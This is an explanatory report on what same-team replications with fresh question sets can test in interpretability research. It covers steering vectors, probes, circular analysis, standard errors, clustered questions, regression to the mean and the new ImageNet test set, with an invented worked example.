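# Same-team replication on new question sets in interpretability research: what it can and cannot overturn

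## How an interpretability finding depends on its questions

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Most of this work concerns language models, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and the model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next word. Researchers record activations, or change them while the model runs, to find out which ones matter for a given behaviour.

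Interpretability researchers nearly always measure an effect over a set of questions put to the model and report the average. Another set would have given a somewhat different average, so a team sometimes retests its own finding on questions that played no part in it, which is roughly what a same-team replication is. How much the replication can overturn depends on how the first questions shaped the original result, which they usually did at several points.

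### Four kinds of finding

In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) describe a software toolkit for interpretability experiments and try it on two published studies and a small case of their own. Together, the three cases include a simple example of each common kind of finding.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, in this case truth, from a model's activations. The researchers give the model true and false statements, for instance about cities, record the activations at the end of each statement, and train the probe to tell the true statements from the false ones.

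Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. One such vector, a "truth direction", is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues built one from statements about cities and the negations of those statements, then added it while LLaMA-2-13B processed false statements about Spanish–English translations. This closed 88% of the gap between the model's scores for false and for true statements.

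Researchers can also remove activations or swap them for others. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the small model GPT-2 continues with "Mary". Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the model's attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word to another. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on an altered sentence, and found three heads for which this damaged the correct answer most. Yet replacing the output of all three with an average left the model's preference for the right name almost unchanged (3.484 before, 3.520 after), so the swaps do not show that the model needs these heads to answer correctly.

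The last kind concerns learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and each entry is a feature. In the model Gemma 2 2B, one feature becomes active on the word "California". Bayat Makou and colleagues found it using six sentences. All six contained "California", so they cannot show how the feature responds to other states, such as Nevada. The researchers warn that their search does not show that the feature responds only to California.

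Probe results also depend on the choice of examples. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user whether or not the user is right. A probe trained on carelessly chosen examples may learn to detect agreement of any kind. The training set therefore includes replies that agree with a correct user, labelled as candid, which make up 29% of the candid examples. A probe that has learned only agreement gets these replies wrong, but it could have looked excellent if they had been left out.

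So a finding that sounds like a fact about a model is a fact about the model on certain questions, plus an inference about how it handles other questions. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes this in terms of samples and populations. Trott mainly asks whether a mechanism found in one model, such as GPT-2, also exists in others, but a footnote adds prompts as a source of variation.

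### Where questions enter a steering study

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, asked whether ready-made vectors for roles such as "Skeptic" reduce sycophancy as effectively as a vector made for that purpose. They tested the purpose-made vector on two models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B.

The vector comes from about 2,000 questions, each with one sycophantic and one honest answer option. It is the average difference between the model's activations on the two options. The questions came from two datasets that do not overlap with the one used for testing.

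Researchers must also choose where to add the vector and how strongly. Kelkar and colleagues took their choice of layer, a middle one in each model, from an existing library. To choose the strength, they tried eight non-zero values on a separate set of questions, because choosing it on the test questions "would inflate the results". Many teams also search over layers, which multiplies the number of combinations. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, describe a full search over 22 layers and five strengths, or 110 runs for each behaviour. They built each vector from 300 multiple-choice questions, chose among the settings on 50 others, and reported results on a further 50.

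Kelkar and colleagues tested the vector on 150 questions in each of three splits. They asked every question twice, with the options in opposite order, because Gemma has a 93% bias towards option A. The vector lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 8.9 percentage points on Gemma, from 59.7%, and by 20.9 points on Qwen, from 84%. In each split, between 18 and 22 of the 150 test questions had also been used for tuning in another split. The team discloses this overlap in a footnote but has not measured its effect, which may well be small.

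The choice of questions also affects scoring, because a scorer can be right about some questions and wrong about others. Kelkar and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answer letters. This measure is exact and takes little compute, but it can pick up a bias toward one letter. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that such a letter effect dominated the two-option measure of sycophancy at the layers where steering seemed to have the most effect.

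Scoring free-text answers introduces other errors. On a side test of 16 factual claims, a keyword scorer counted 9 good answers from the model steered with the purpose-made vector, but a later review by an AI model found the correct fact in all 16. In one case the model had agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, and the keyword scorer had classified the answer as hedging. The reviewing model knew which vector had produced each answer, so its verdict is also open to doubt. Hundia and colleagues point out that very strong steering produces broken text, which a judge may count as a successful "hallucination". They discarded any setting at which fewer than 29 of 32 answers were fluent.

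A finding also depends on which questions researchers score. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) checked 30 interpretability projects by running their code. One project, by an AI research agent, reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the agent had computed its figure on only a subset of the examples. The error made this result look worse, but scoring a subset can just as easily make a result look better.

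### What reuse does to a result

Suppose a team tries 110 settings on 50 questions and reports the best score. Each score depends partly on how good the setting is and partly on how well it happens to suit those questions. Choosing the highest score selects for both, so the chosen setting tends to score lower on other questions.

If all 110 settings had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, the best one would score around 85% on 50 questions by chance. Real settings are tested on the same questions and neighbouring layers behave alike, so their errors are far from independent. This makes the inflation smaller than 15 points but does not eliminate it.

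Neuroscientists call it circular analysis, or "double dipping", when researchers use the same data first to decide what to test and then to test it (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*). This can happen unintentionally. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they lose track of which came first. The same risk arises at every stage of a steering study. A team can adjust the vector after a weak test, drop questions that seem badly worded, or rewrite the judge's instructions after reading the answers.

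The size of the effect varies a good deal in practice. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports the most worrying figures, though for models of brain recordings, not language. Choosing the probed layer on separate data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine of the cases, an inner layer had seemed to beat the model's output but did worse than the output once the layer was chosen without the test data.

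The same kind of optimism has been smaller for language-model probes. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports 0.001 to 0.019, with twelve layers to choose from. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which checked a probe for correct answers, found a difference of 0.005 on one model and a difference of 0.026 in the opposite direction on another. For ordinary benchmark scores, which don't involve looking inside the model, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a consistent upward bias when developers publish the same score they used to pick the winning configuration.

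None of these checks involved steering. But by the arithmetic above, the risk rises with more settings and fewer questions, so it is high for a search over 110 settings on only 50 questions.

Reusing the same questions can also mislead researchers about where in the model something happens. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, before a model writes a program, whether the program will work. The layer it reads was chosen afresh on each of 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks. A single split would have given one best layer, but across all 50, layer 30 was chosen 16 times, layer 29 was chosen 13 times and layer 33 was chosen 8 times.

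### An invented example, and the terms needed to read it

In an invented example, a team makes a steering vector meant to make a model's answers more truthful. The team asks the model 50 questions, each once without the vector and once with it, and a scorer rates each answer from 0 to 100. On average, steering raises the score by 12 points.

The 12-point gain is an estimate of the average gain over all questions of this kind, which nobody can observe. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe a point estimate as the effect size most compatible with the data, if all the other assumptions behind the calculation are correct.

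The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one set of questions to another. In the invented run, the gain has a standard deviation of 40 points across questions, so steering makes the answer worse on many of them. With 50 questions, the standard error is 40 divided by the square root of 50, or 5.66 points. To halve it, the team would need four times as many questions.

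A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above it, here from 0.9 to 23.1 points. If many teams computed such intervals from sound studies, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, but this does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

The p-value for the invented run is 0.034. This is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as this one if steering made no difference on average and every other assumption held, not the probability that the vector does nothing. Greenland and colleagues stress that the other assumptions cover how the analysis was conducted, including that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analysis to present. If the team had picked the best of 110 settings on these same 50 questions, neither the p-value nor the interval would have its usual meaning.

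The false-positive rate is the share of tests that give a significant result when there is no effect. With the usual cut-off of p = 0.05, it is 5% for a single test. Twenty independent tests of vectors with no effect would produce at least one significant result 64% of the time.

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size. If the true gain were 12 points, a run with 50 questions would reach significance 56% of the time and a run with 200 questions 99% of the time. If the true gain were 3 points, the figures would be 8% and 19%.

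Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. With 50 questions, only a gain above 11.1 points is significant, so if the true gain were 3 points, any run that found a significant gain would overstate it almost fourfold. Makin and Orban de Xivry show the same effect in simulated data. Between unrelated variables, the correlations that were significant by chance ranged roughly from 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 observations, and from 0.2 to 0.25 with 100.

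Some months later, the same hypothetical team repeats the study with the same vector on 200 new questions. This time the gain is 3 points.

| Invented data | Questions | Average gain | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 50 | 12 points | 5.66 | 0.9 to 23.1 | 0.034 |
| Follow-up run | 200 | 3 points | 2.83 | −2.5 to 8.5 | 0.29 |

The follow-up interval includes zero and excludes 12, while the original interval includes 3. One team member might say that the effect failed to appear, and another that it is still there but smaller than they thought. A third might ask how they chose the layer and the strength. The team has to decide how the follow-up changes what they can conclude from the original result.

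## When a follow-up counts as a replication

A team's follow-up counts against its original result only if both runs tested the same claim. Whether they did depends on what the team originally claimed, what it changed between the runs and, to a small extent, whose definition of replication it uses.

### Three definitions

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes two terms that different fields use in contradictory ways. Reproducibility means getting consistent computational results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies that aim to answer the same scientific question, each with its own data. The report also defines generalizability, which is how far results apply in other contexts or populations. The committee adds that a replication need not simply pass or fail,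 since the best answer may be a matter of degree.

In psychology, a study gets its own data by recruiting new participants. With a language model, a follow-up that tests a claim about questions in general has to use new questions. If the model always picks its most probable next word, asking it the same 50 questions again should return the same answers, and the team learns nothing new about the vector. If the model picks words at random according to their probabilities, the answers will differ, but they will show only how much the result varies on those 50 questions.

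In statistics, researchers treat part of an experiment as a random factor if they see it as a sample from a larger population, and as a fixed factor if they care about that particular thing. Machery (2020), in *What Is a Replication?*, uses this distinction to define a replication as an experiment that resamples whatever the original experiment treated as random, in order to assess how reliable the original was. In a steering study, the questions would usually be random, while the model, the vector and the scorer would be fixed. Matarese (2022), in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, disputes Machery's account but accepts that it could reshape the debate in psychology if it were correct.

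In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) define a replication as a study for which every possible outcome would be evidence about an earlier claim. A consistent result must raise confidence in the claim and an inconsistent one must lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. If researchers would keep their confidence after a failure, they are testing how far the claim generalizes. Nosek and Errington reject the common definition of replication as repeating a study's procedure to see if the finding recurs.

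The follow-up with 200 new questions can count as a replication under one of these definitions but not another. Under the National Academies' definition, it is a replication because it collects new answers to address the same scientific question. Under Machery's, it depends on how the team treated the first 50 questions. If the team treated them as a sample from a large pool of factual questions, the follow-up is a replication because it draws a new sample from that pool. But if they asked for the capitals of the 50 US states, and the claim was only about those capitals, the follow-up is not a replication because the first study already covered the whole set.

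Nosek and Errington argue that whether a follow-up counts as a replication depends on what the team would conclude from a failure. Suppose the first questions were about geography and the new ones are about medicine. If a team member would explain a poor result by saying that medicine is harder, they would not count it against the original claim, so for them the run is not a replication. The same run is a replication for a colleague who believes that the vector works on any factual question. Nosek and Errington accept that people with different expectations may disagree about whether one study replicates another.

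Applying a scheme from research on people can make new questions look like a bigger change than they are. *Beyond Advocacy* (Liang, Marriott and Purchase, 2026), which offers a planning framework for visualization research, classifies an experiment with different stimuli as "similar" to the original rather than "identical". Researchers in that field can get a new sample by showing the same charts to new participants. A study of one model has no participants, so its new sample normally has to consist of questions.

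### Six kinds of follow-up

The table applies the definitions to a steering vector. The same distinctions hold for a probe.

| Follow-up | Claim it tests again | National Academies | Machery | Nosek and Errington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same code | The reported figure follows from the data and code | Reproduction | Not a replication | Reproduction |
| Held-out part of the original batch | The result does not come from tuning on the other questions | Part of the original study | Part of the original experiment | Part of establishing the claim |
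| Fresh questions, frozen vector | This vector has the effect | Replication | Replication, if the original questions were a sample | Replication, if failure would count against the vector |
| Fresh questions, refitted vector | The procedure produces vectors with the effect | Replication | Replication, if the training questions were also a sample | Replication of a claim about the procedure |
| Same questions, new model | The effect exists beyond the original model | Replication if the scientific question covers both models, otherwise a test of generalizability | Replication only if the original model was a sample | Replication only if the claim covers the new model |
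| Old answers, new scorer | The effect does not depend on the first scorer | Neither reproduction nor replication | Not a replication | Robustness check |

Rerunning the same code on the same questions helps find mistakes, such as the correlation that an AI agent miscalculated and Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues caught. But it cannot show whether the original questions happened to suit the vector.

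The new-model case is harder to classify. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) is an example. Shalev Merin tested whether a digit from a maths question is still present in a model's activations at the end of the prompt, taking 77 questions and making groups of ten prompts that differ in a single digit. The digit was still present in the small model Ouro-1.4B, where a probe that can compare all ten prompts read it with 92–97% accuracy. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, managed only 15–23%, where guessing would give 10%.

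Shalev Merin then ran the same prompts and code on another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A preregistered rule counted the result as a replication if the comparing probe averaged at least 80%, the ordinary probe stayed at or below 30%, and two other conditions held. The comparing probe averaged 88%, the ordinary probe scored at most 14%, and the other conditions held. Because the questions stayed the same, this was a replication in Machery's terms only if the first model represented a population of models. It was a replication in Nosek and Errington's terms provided the claim covered language models in general, as the rule implies. The run could not show whether the 77 questions were unusual. Later tests addressed this with 100 to 150 other questions, on which the comparing probe scored 96% for Ouro-1.4B and 91% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

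The same paper also includes a follow-up with a new scorer. One of its tests asks whether activations follow the arithmetic that a problem requires, for instance whether a sum is easier to read from them than a difference when the problem calls for adding. The first scorer failed on a case where the model certainly computes the value, since it writes that value next. Shalev Merin replaced it with one that uses a different statistic, checked the new scorer on two fresh cases with known answers, and applied it to the saved activations from Ouro-1.4B. Both scorers gave a positive result on those activations. This makes it less likely that the finding came from a flaw in the first scorer, but the follow-up adds no new questions.

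### Replication within one experiment

Researchers sometimes treat a held-out part of the original batch as a second test. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, for example, kept their test questions separate from the ones they used to build and tune their vectors. This keeps tuning from inflating the result, but the result comes from those test questions, so they cannot also be used to retest it. A separate portion that nobody had used would be fresh, as this report uses the term, though it would share any flaw in how the team wrote or collected the batch.

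Researchers can still learn something from dividing up an experiment. Lazic (2025), in *Internal Replication as a Tool for Evaluating Reproducibility in Preclinical Experiments*, recommends that biologists compare an effect across the batches, days, litters or sites of a single experiment. Each of these groups has to include treated and untreated subjects so that researchers can calculate the effect within it.

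Lazic reanalysed the lifespans of 438 mice, some of them given the compound 17α-estradiol, at three sites. Overall, the compound had a clear effect (p = 0.002), but the effect ranged from about zero at one site to large at another, a difference that chance would not easily explain (p = 0.024). A more demanding test of whether the average effect was large relative to the variation between sites gave p = 0.254, though with only three sites it had little power.

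A steering team can do the same by reporting the gain for each topic or source of questions. If the 12 points come almost entirely from one topic, the average poorly predicts the gain on the others. But batches are often only partly independent. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues tested the same vector on all three of their splits, so a vector that was good by luck would do well on all of them. Lazic compares internal replication to validating a prediction model on held-out data, which is useful but weaker than a test on completely independent data. Authors can fairly call this "internal replication" as long as they keep the word "internal".

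### Freezing the vector or making a new one

Suppose a procedure A turns a set of training questions T into a vector A(T), and let g(v) be the average gain that a vector v gives over all questions of the relevant kind. The original run estimates g(A(T)). A follow-up that keeps the same vector but uses different test questions estimates g(A(T)) again. A follow-up that makes a new vector from new training questions T′ estimates a different quantity, g(A(T′)).

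Freezing the vector therefore tests whether that particular vector makes the model more truthful, while refitting tests whether vectors made the same way do. Authors often write as if they had shown both. In the invented example, the team kept the vector, so the 3 points are a second estimate of its effect. If they had made a new one, the low score might mean that the original gain was exaggerated, or only that the new vector was worse.

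A team with enough questions can test both the frozen vector and a new one made by the same method. If only the new vector works, the method may be sound and the original vector a poor example of it. If only the frozen vector works, the method may not reliably produce good vectors. One new vector is a small sample for either conclusion, so it is better to make several.

Shalev Merin's study shows how the choice between refitting a probe and reusing it unchanged can affect a result. Some prompts contained an irrelevant sentence such as "a nearby park has 43 benches". Probes fitted to the digits in these sentences read them with 96–100% accuracy. A probe fitted to digits that the problem needed scored 78–97% when applied unchanged to the irrelevant ones. The refitted probes show that the information is present in both cases, but the unchanged probe is needed to show that the model represents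 it in largely the same way in both.

Refitting also brings back the risk of tuning on the test questions, so the new vector needs its own training and tuning questions, separate from the ones used to test it.

Researchers usually have to refit a vector for a new model rather than copy it from the old one, because two models do not generally share a coordinate system for their activations. A failure in the new model is therefore weak evidence about the old vector.

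### Is preregistration part of the definition?

A study can use a preregistered rule without being a replication, though the two are easy to confuse because replication projects so often use such rules. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) had a preregistered rule but was not a replication.

The study was about the features of a sparse autoencoder in Gemma 2 2B. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space, and any two directions define a plane. Richards measured the holonomy of these planes, which is roughly how much a small set of axes turns when carried around a loop, per unit of area enclosed. The prediction was that planes made from two active features would have more holonomy than planes made from one active and one inactive feature.

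The prediction that planes with two active features would have more holonomy would pass only if the whole 95% interval lay above a 25% increase, and fail if the whole interval lay below that. On 390 text passages, those planes instead had about 26% less holonomy, so the prediction failed. Richards had revised the design once, before collecting the experimental data, because a planning figure came from the wrong point in the model. Checks made after the design was final do not count toward the verdict. In one of them, a distortion in the measurement accounted for about 40% of the variation in the difference between the two kinds of plane.

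To Richards's knowledge, nobody had measured holonomy inside a language model of this type before, so there was no earlier result to replicate. A replication could now apply the same measurements to new passages and predict a decrease, but it would need a new rule. If Richards had required the whole interval to lie beyond a 20% decrease, which is as far from zero on the logarithmic scale as the original threshold, the reversal would have been inconclusive, because the interval runs from a decrease of about 36% to one of about 14%.

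So preregistration is not enough to make a study a replication, but it is less obvious whether a replication needs it. Nosek and Errington require researchers to commit to taking every outcome seriously. A team with nothing in writing can decide that the new questions were not a fair test if the result is 3 points, and announce a success if it is 9. That team would not have taken every outcome seriously, which is a good argument for making preregistration part of the definition.

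It would be too strict, though, to exclude every follow-up without a registered plan.

The definitions from the National Academies and Machery do not mention preregistration, and Nosek and Errington accept that researchers cannot always commit in advance, often because they already know the results. The 200 questions are equally new whether or not the team filed a plan. If the original claim was clear, readers can often work out which results would have counted against it. Preregistration is better understood as a way to make the test more severe. A false claim is less likely to survive if the team cannot change the standard after seeing the result.

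Some tests are more severe than others, and Shalev Merin labels each analysis accordingly. In a "pre-registered" analysis, the thresholds were final before the run. "Rule before running" marks a later analysis whose rule was written down before the result was known. An "exploratory" analysis had its rule in the code before the data existed, but not in a frozen plan. A "pilot" served only to design a later study. The other analyses are "post hoc", and some of them had no rule at all. The original Ouro-1.4B result on copied digits was exploratory, so the Qwen run was a more severe test than the original.

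### When to use another word

Even a preregistered follow-up on new questions may test a different claim from the original. In two further studies, Shalev Merin gave Ouro-1.4B word problems with the answer a + b − c and looked for the sum a + b, which the model never writes. The main measure was how much better a probe read a + b than other combinations of the numbers. In Study 1, this margin was 0.118, below the required 0.15, so the result was unclear.

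Study 2 used 12 new problem templates, additional controls, a different way of scoring the digits and a threshold of 0.025 chosen after Study 1. Its margin of 0.075 passed the new threshold but would have failed the old one. Shalev Merin rescored Study 1 the new way and got a margin of 0.048, so the two results are closer than their verdicts suggest. Study 2 was a preregistered test of a weaker claim, not a retest of the original one, which the paper discloses with the label "bar set after Study 1".

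A follow-up is an extension if the original claim would stand even if the follow-up failed. For example, Richards proposes an experiment in which the two kinds of plane are matched for how strongly their features are active. If the difference between them disappeared, the first measurement would still be correct, and activation strength would be a likely explanation for it. A test in a new model or language is also an extension if the original claim did not cover that model or language.

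A follow-up is a second exploratory run rather than a replication if the team was still making choices based on the new answers, such as picking the layer, changing the scorer or dropping questions. The team has then used the new questions for tuning. The run may still be worth publishing, but its findings will have to be tested on another set of questions.

### The objection that no replication is exact

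No study is ever repeated exactly, as Nosek and Errington acknowledge. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (Mack, Berens and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 replication papers from 2016 to 2025 and found no strict exact replications. About two-thirds had changed several aspects of the original study, and the changes were often hard to identify from the paper.

Interpretability researchers can keep more of the original study the same than most researchers can. If a model's weights are public, a team can keep the model, the vector and the code and change only the questions. Richards reports results that are identical to the last bit on one type of hardware, but doesn't promise the same on others. The new questions will still differ from the old ones in topic, length, difficulty and much else, so a critic can always attribute a failed replication to one of those differences.

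A claim can specify which differences should not matter. Nosek and Errington give the example of time of day, which should be irrelevant to a study of personality and parenting but may be critical in a study of daily biological rhythms. The hypothetical team could claim that its vector raises the truthfulness score of one named model on short factual questions in English, whatever the topic, with a given prompt and scorer. Medical questions would then test the claim, while Spanish questions would test whether it extends to another language. If the claim covered only the original 50 questions, nobody could replicate it, but it would also be of little use. How much a permitted difference might change the effect size is a separate, statistical question.

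A claim can also turn out to omit a condition that matters. Otto Loewi showed in frogs that nerves can signal by releasing a chemical, but he and others later failed to repeat the result. Researchers eventually realized that the original frogs were winter frogs, and that the effect is much harder to demonstrate in summer frogs. Nosek and Errington regard this as progress, because further tests supported the revised claim. The invented team may likewise be right that its new questions were harder. Its new claim would then be that the vector helps with easier questions, and it would need fresh easy questions to test that.

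## What a fresh question set tests

A team that replaces its 50 questions with 200 new ones tests whether its effect holds for questions of that kind or only for the original 50. The new questions can settle this or barely help, depending on how the team chose them.

### Questions as a sample

Herbert Clark described this problem in psychology in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). He criticized language researchers for treating people as a random factor but words as a fixed one when they analysed their experiments. A significant result therefore meant that other people would probably respond in the same way to the same words, but the researchers usually claimed that the effect would appear with other words too.

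In *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015) recommend that replications use new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli than the original study. A study with few stimuli typically cannot reach full power however many people take part. One of their examples is the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take bigger risks than individuals. Nearly all the evidence came from a single set of stimuli, which turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

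*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the same idea to tests of language models. It assumes that the questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population", and that researchers want the average score over that population. The score on one question is then the sum of the model's average over endless attempts at that question and the random deviation of a single answer from that average.

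Teams usually write their questions or take them from a dataset, rather than drawing them at random from all possible factual questions. A standard error therefore estimates how much a result would vary across question sets produced the same way, but not how much it would change if somebody else wrote the questions.

How much the choice of questions matters also depends on the effect. Trott used ten English stories to measure how strongly certain attention heads attend to the preceding word or word fragment. The heads behaved very similarly across the stories, so an eleventh would probably have added little. In the invented steering study, the gain has a standard deviation of 40 points across questions, so a new set could easily give a different result.

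### More answers or more questions

A team that wants a more precise result can ask more questions or collect more answers to the ones it has. For n questions with k attempts at each, the standard error of the average gain is

√((B + W/k) / n)

where an attempt is one answer with the vector and one without. B is the between-question variance, or how much the true gain differs from one question to another. W is the within-question variance, or how much the measured gain on a single question differs from one attempt to another.

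So far, the invented team has made one attempt at each question. Suppose it makes ten, averages them, and gets the same results. The standard deviation is still 40 points, so the variance is 1,600. Ten attempts would give this variance if B is 1,296 and W is 3,040, since 1,296 + 3,040/10 = 1,600.

| Questions | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 5.66 |
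| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5.15 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.83 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.47 |

Making ten times as many attempts at the same 50 questions reduces the error by only 9%, and even unlimited attempts would leave it at 5.09. Using four times as many questions halves the error. For a fixed number of attempts, it is best to use as many questions as possible and attempt each one once, although good questions take time to write and model answers are usually cheap.

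Miller gives a similar example in which each answer is either right or wrong and the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers per question can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

If the model answers with a single letter, a team can avoid this source of error by reading the probability of the correct letter, much as Kelkar and colleagues did. Miller advises against making the model always pick its most probable word merely to reduce the error. A question that the model gets right 60% of the time would then count as always right, and one at 40% as always wrong, so scores would differ more between questions. In Miller's example, the between-question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance with one randomly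 sampled answer per question, so the change does not reduce the error.

The steering team asks the same questions with and without the vector, so a hard question tends to lower both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. Miller recommends such paired comparisons wherever they are practical. The team cannot pair its two runs because they use different questions, so the difference between 12 points and 3 points is less certain than either figure.

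### Questions that come in families

The 200 new questions count as 200 only if they are independent. Suppose the team wrote 20 templates, such as "What is the capital of ...?", and completed each one in ten ways. If the vector helps with one capital, it probably helps with others. Let the correlation between the gains on two questions from the same template be 0.2, which is fairly low. With m questions per template and a correlation of ρ, n questions carry as much information as

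n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here that is 200 / 2.8, or about 71.

Accounting for the templates raises the follow-up's standard error from 2.83 to 4.73 points and widens its 95% interval from between −2.5 and 8.5 to between −6.3 and 12.3. The wider interval includes the original estimate of 12 points, which the earlier one excluded. If the team had ignored the templates, it would have reported a conflict between the two runs that its data do not support.

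Completing the templates in more ways would not help much. With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.2, the team can never get more information than 100 independent questions would give. If it wrote 100 templates and used each one twice, its 200 questions would give about as much information as 167 independent ones.

Miller shows that the problem is common in real tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and accounting for this grouping made the standard error three times as large. For MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error grew by a factor of 1.9, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.3 between versions of the same problem. For RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only 10%. These figures are for scores, and gains from steering may be either more or less similar within a group than scores are.

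The team can calculate a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between questions from the same template. If every template has the same number of questions, the team can instead average the gains within each template and treat the 20 averages as its data. Either way, it should report the number of templates alongside the number of questions.

### Checking that the new questions are new

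If a follow-up reuses questions from the original run, any luck in the original results on those questions can carry over. Suppose the vector's true gain is 3 points and 20 of the 200 new questions are copies of old ones. If the copies again gain 12 points on average, the follow-up will show a gain of 3.9 points instead of 3. If half the questions are copies, it will show 7.5.

Exact copies are easy to find once the team has removed differences in capitalization, punctuation and the order of answer options. For near copies, a program can rank all pairs of old and new questions by shared phrases or similar meaning, and a person can then read the closest pairs. A person needs to read them because wording is an unreliable guide to whether two questions test the same fact. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which country is governed from Paris?" share few words but depend on the same fact,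 while "What is the capital of Ghana?" differs from the first question by only one word but depends on a different fact.

To find shared templates, the team can replace all names and numbers with blanks and compare what remains. A question with new numbers in an old template is new, but it cannot show whether the effect holds when the wording changes. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, where they trained models to solve physics problems. Their test problems had new values but the same template structure as the training problems, so they leave open whether the improvement would carry over to independently written problems.

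Questions with different wording may still come from the same textbook, web page or author, and so concentrate on the same topics and repeat the same mistakes. The team should record where each question came from, and can reserve whole sources for the follow-up. For some of their tests, Ran and colleagues kept two whole textbooks out of training.

The comparison has to cover every question that influenced the original result, including those the team used to build the vector, choose the layer and strength, and try out the scorer. A team can easily forget its tuning questions, as the overlap between splits in Kelkar and colleagues' study illustrates.

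Strict removal leaves only awkward questions for the follow-up if the original team took the clearest ones from a source. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) worried about a similar problem when they built new test sets for image classifiers in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They kept their sets small compared with the original datasets to avoid having to use any hard images the first collectors had left behind.

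### Choosing questions by the model's earlier answers

A team testing a vector for truthfulness may want questions that the model gets wrong without the vector, because questions it already gets right leave little room for improvement. But the model gets some questions wrong by chance and will get them right next time.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. If the team asks every question once, keeps the half that the model got wrong, and asks those again without any vector, the model will get a third of them right. A team that used the first answers as its baseline would credit a useless vector with a gain of 33 percentage points.

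Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Extreme results tend to be followed by less extreme ones, because the luck that helped make them extreme does not repeat. Selecting questions based on more answers reduces the problem. If the team kept only questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, about 8% of the next answers would be right. It is better to use the first answers only to choose questions, and then collect new answers both with and without the vector.

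If the model always picks its most probable word, its baseline answers repeat exactly, but selection still biases the score. Every chosen question starts with a wrong answer, so random changes to the answers can only raise the score. The team can measure this bias by also steering with a random vector of the same strength.

Choosing questions by how much the vector raised their scores is also risky. If gains roughly follow a normal distribution, a question that appeared to gain 60 points in the invented run with ten attempts per question would gain about 51 on average if the team asked it again. With one attempt per question, the average would be about 26.

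Matching can cause the same error in a less obvious way. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain it with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Somebody flips every coin ten times and picks out the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. Their results match those of the rigged coins, and only new flips would reveal the difference. A team does something similar when it picks new questions that appear as difficult as the old ones, if it has measured that difficulty with only a few answers.

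### The new ImageNet test set

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years, so the classifiers might have adapted to those images. To find out, Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid annotators the original labelling instructions.

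Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The classifier that did best on the old images went from 82.9% accuracy on those to 72.2% on the new ones. With 10,000 images, the margin of error from random sampling is at most one point, so it could not explain the drop.

Recht and colleagues then considered whether years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop in accuracy. If so, the most recent classifiers should have lost the most, since their developers had the most earlier results to build on. But better classifiers lost slightly less. Each additional point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, but they could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowered every classifier's accuracy by about the same amount.

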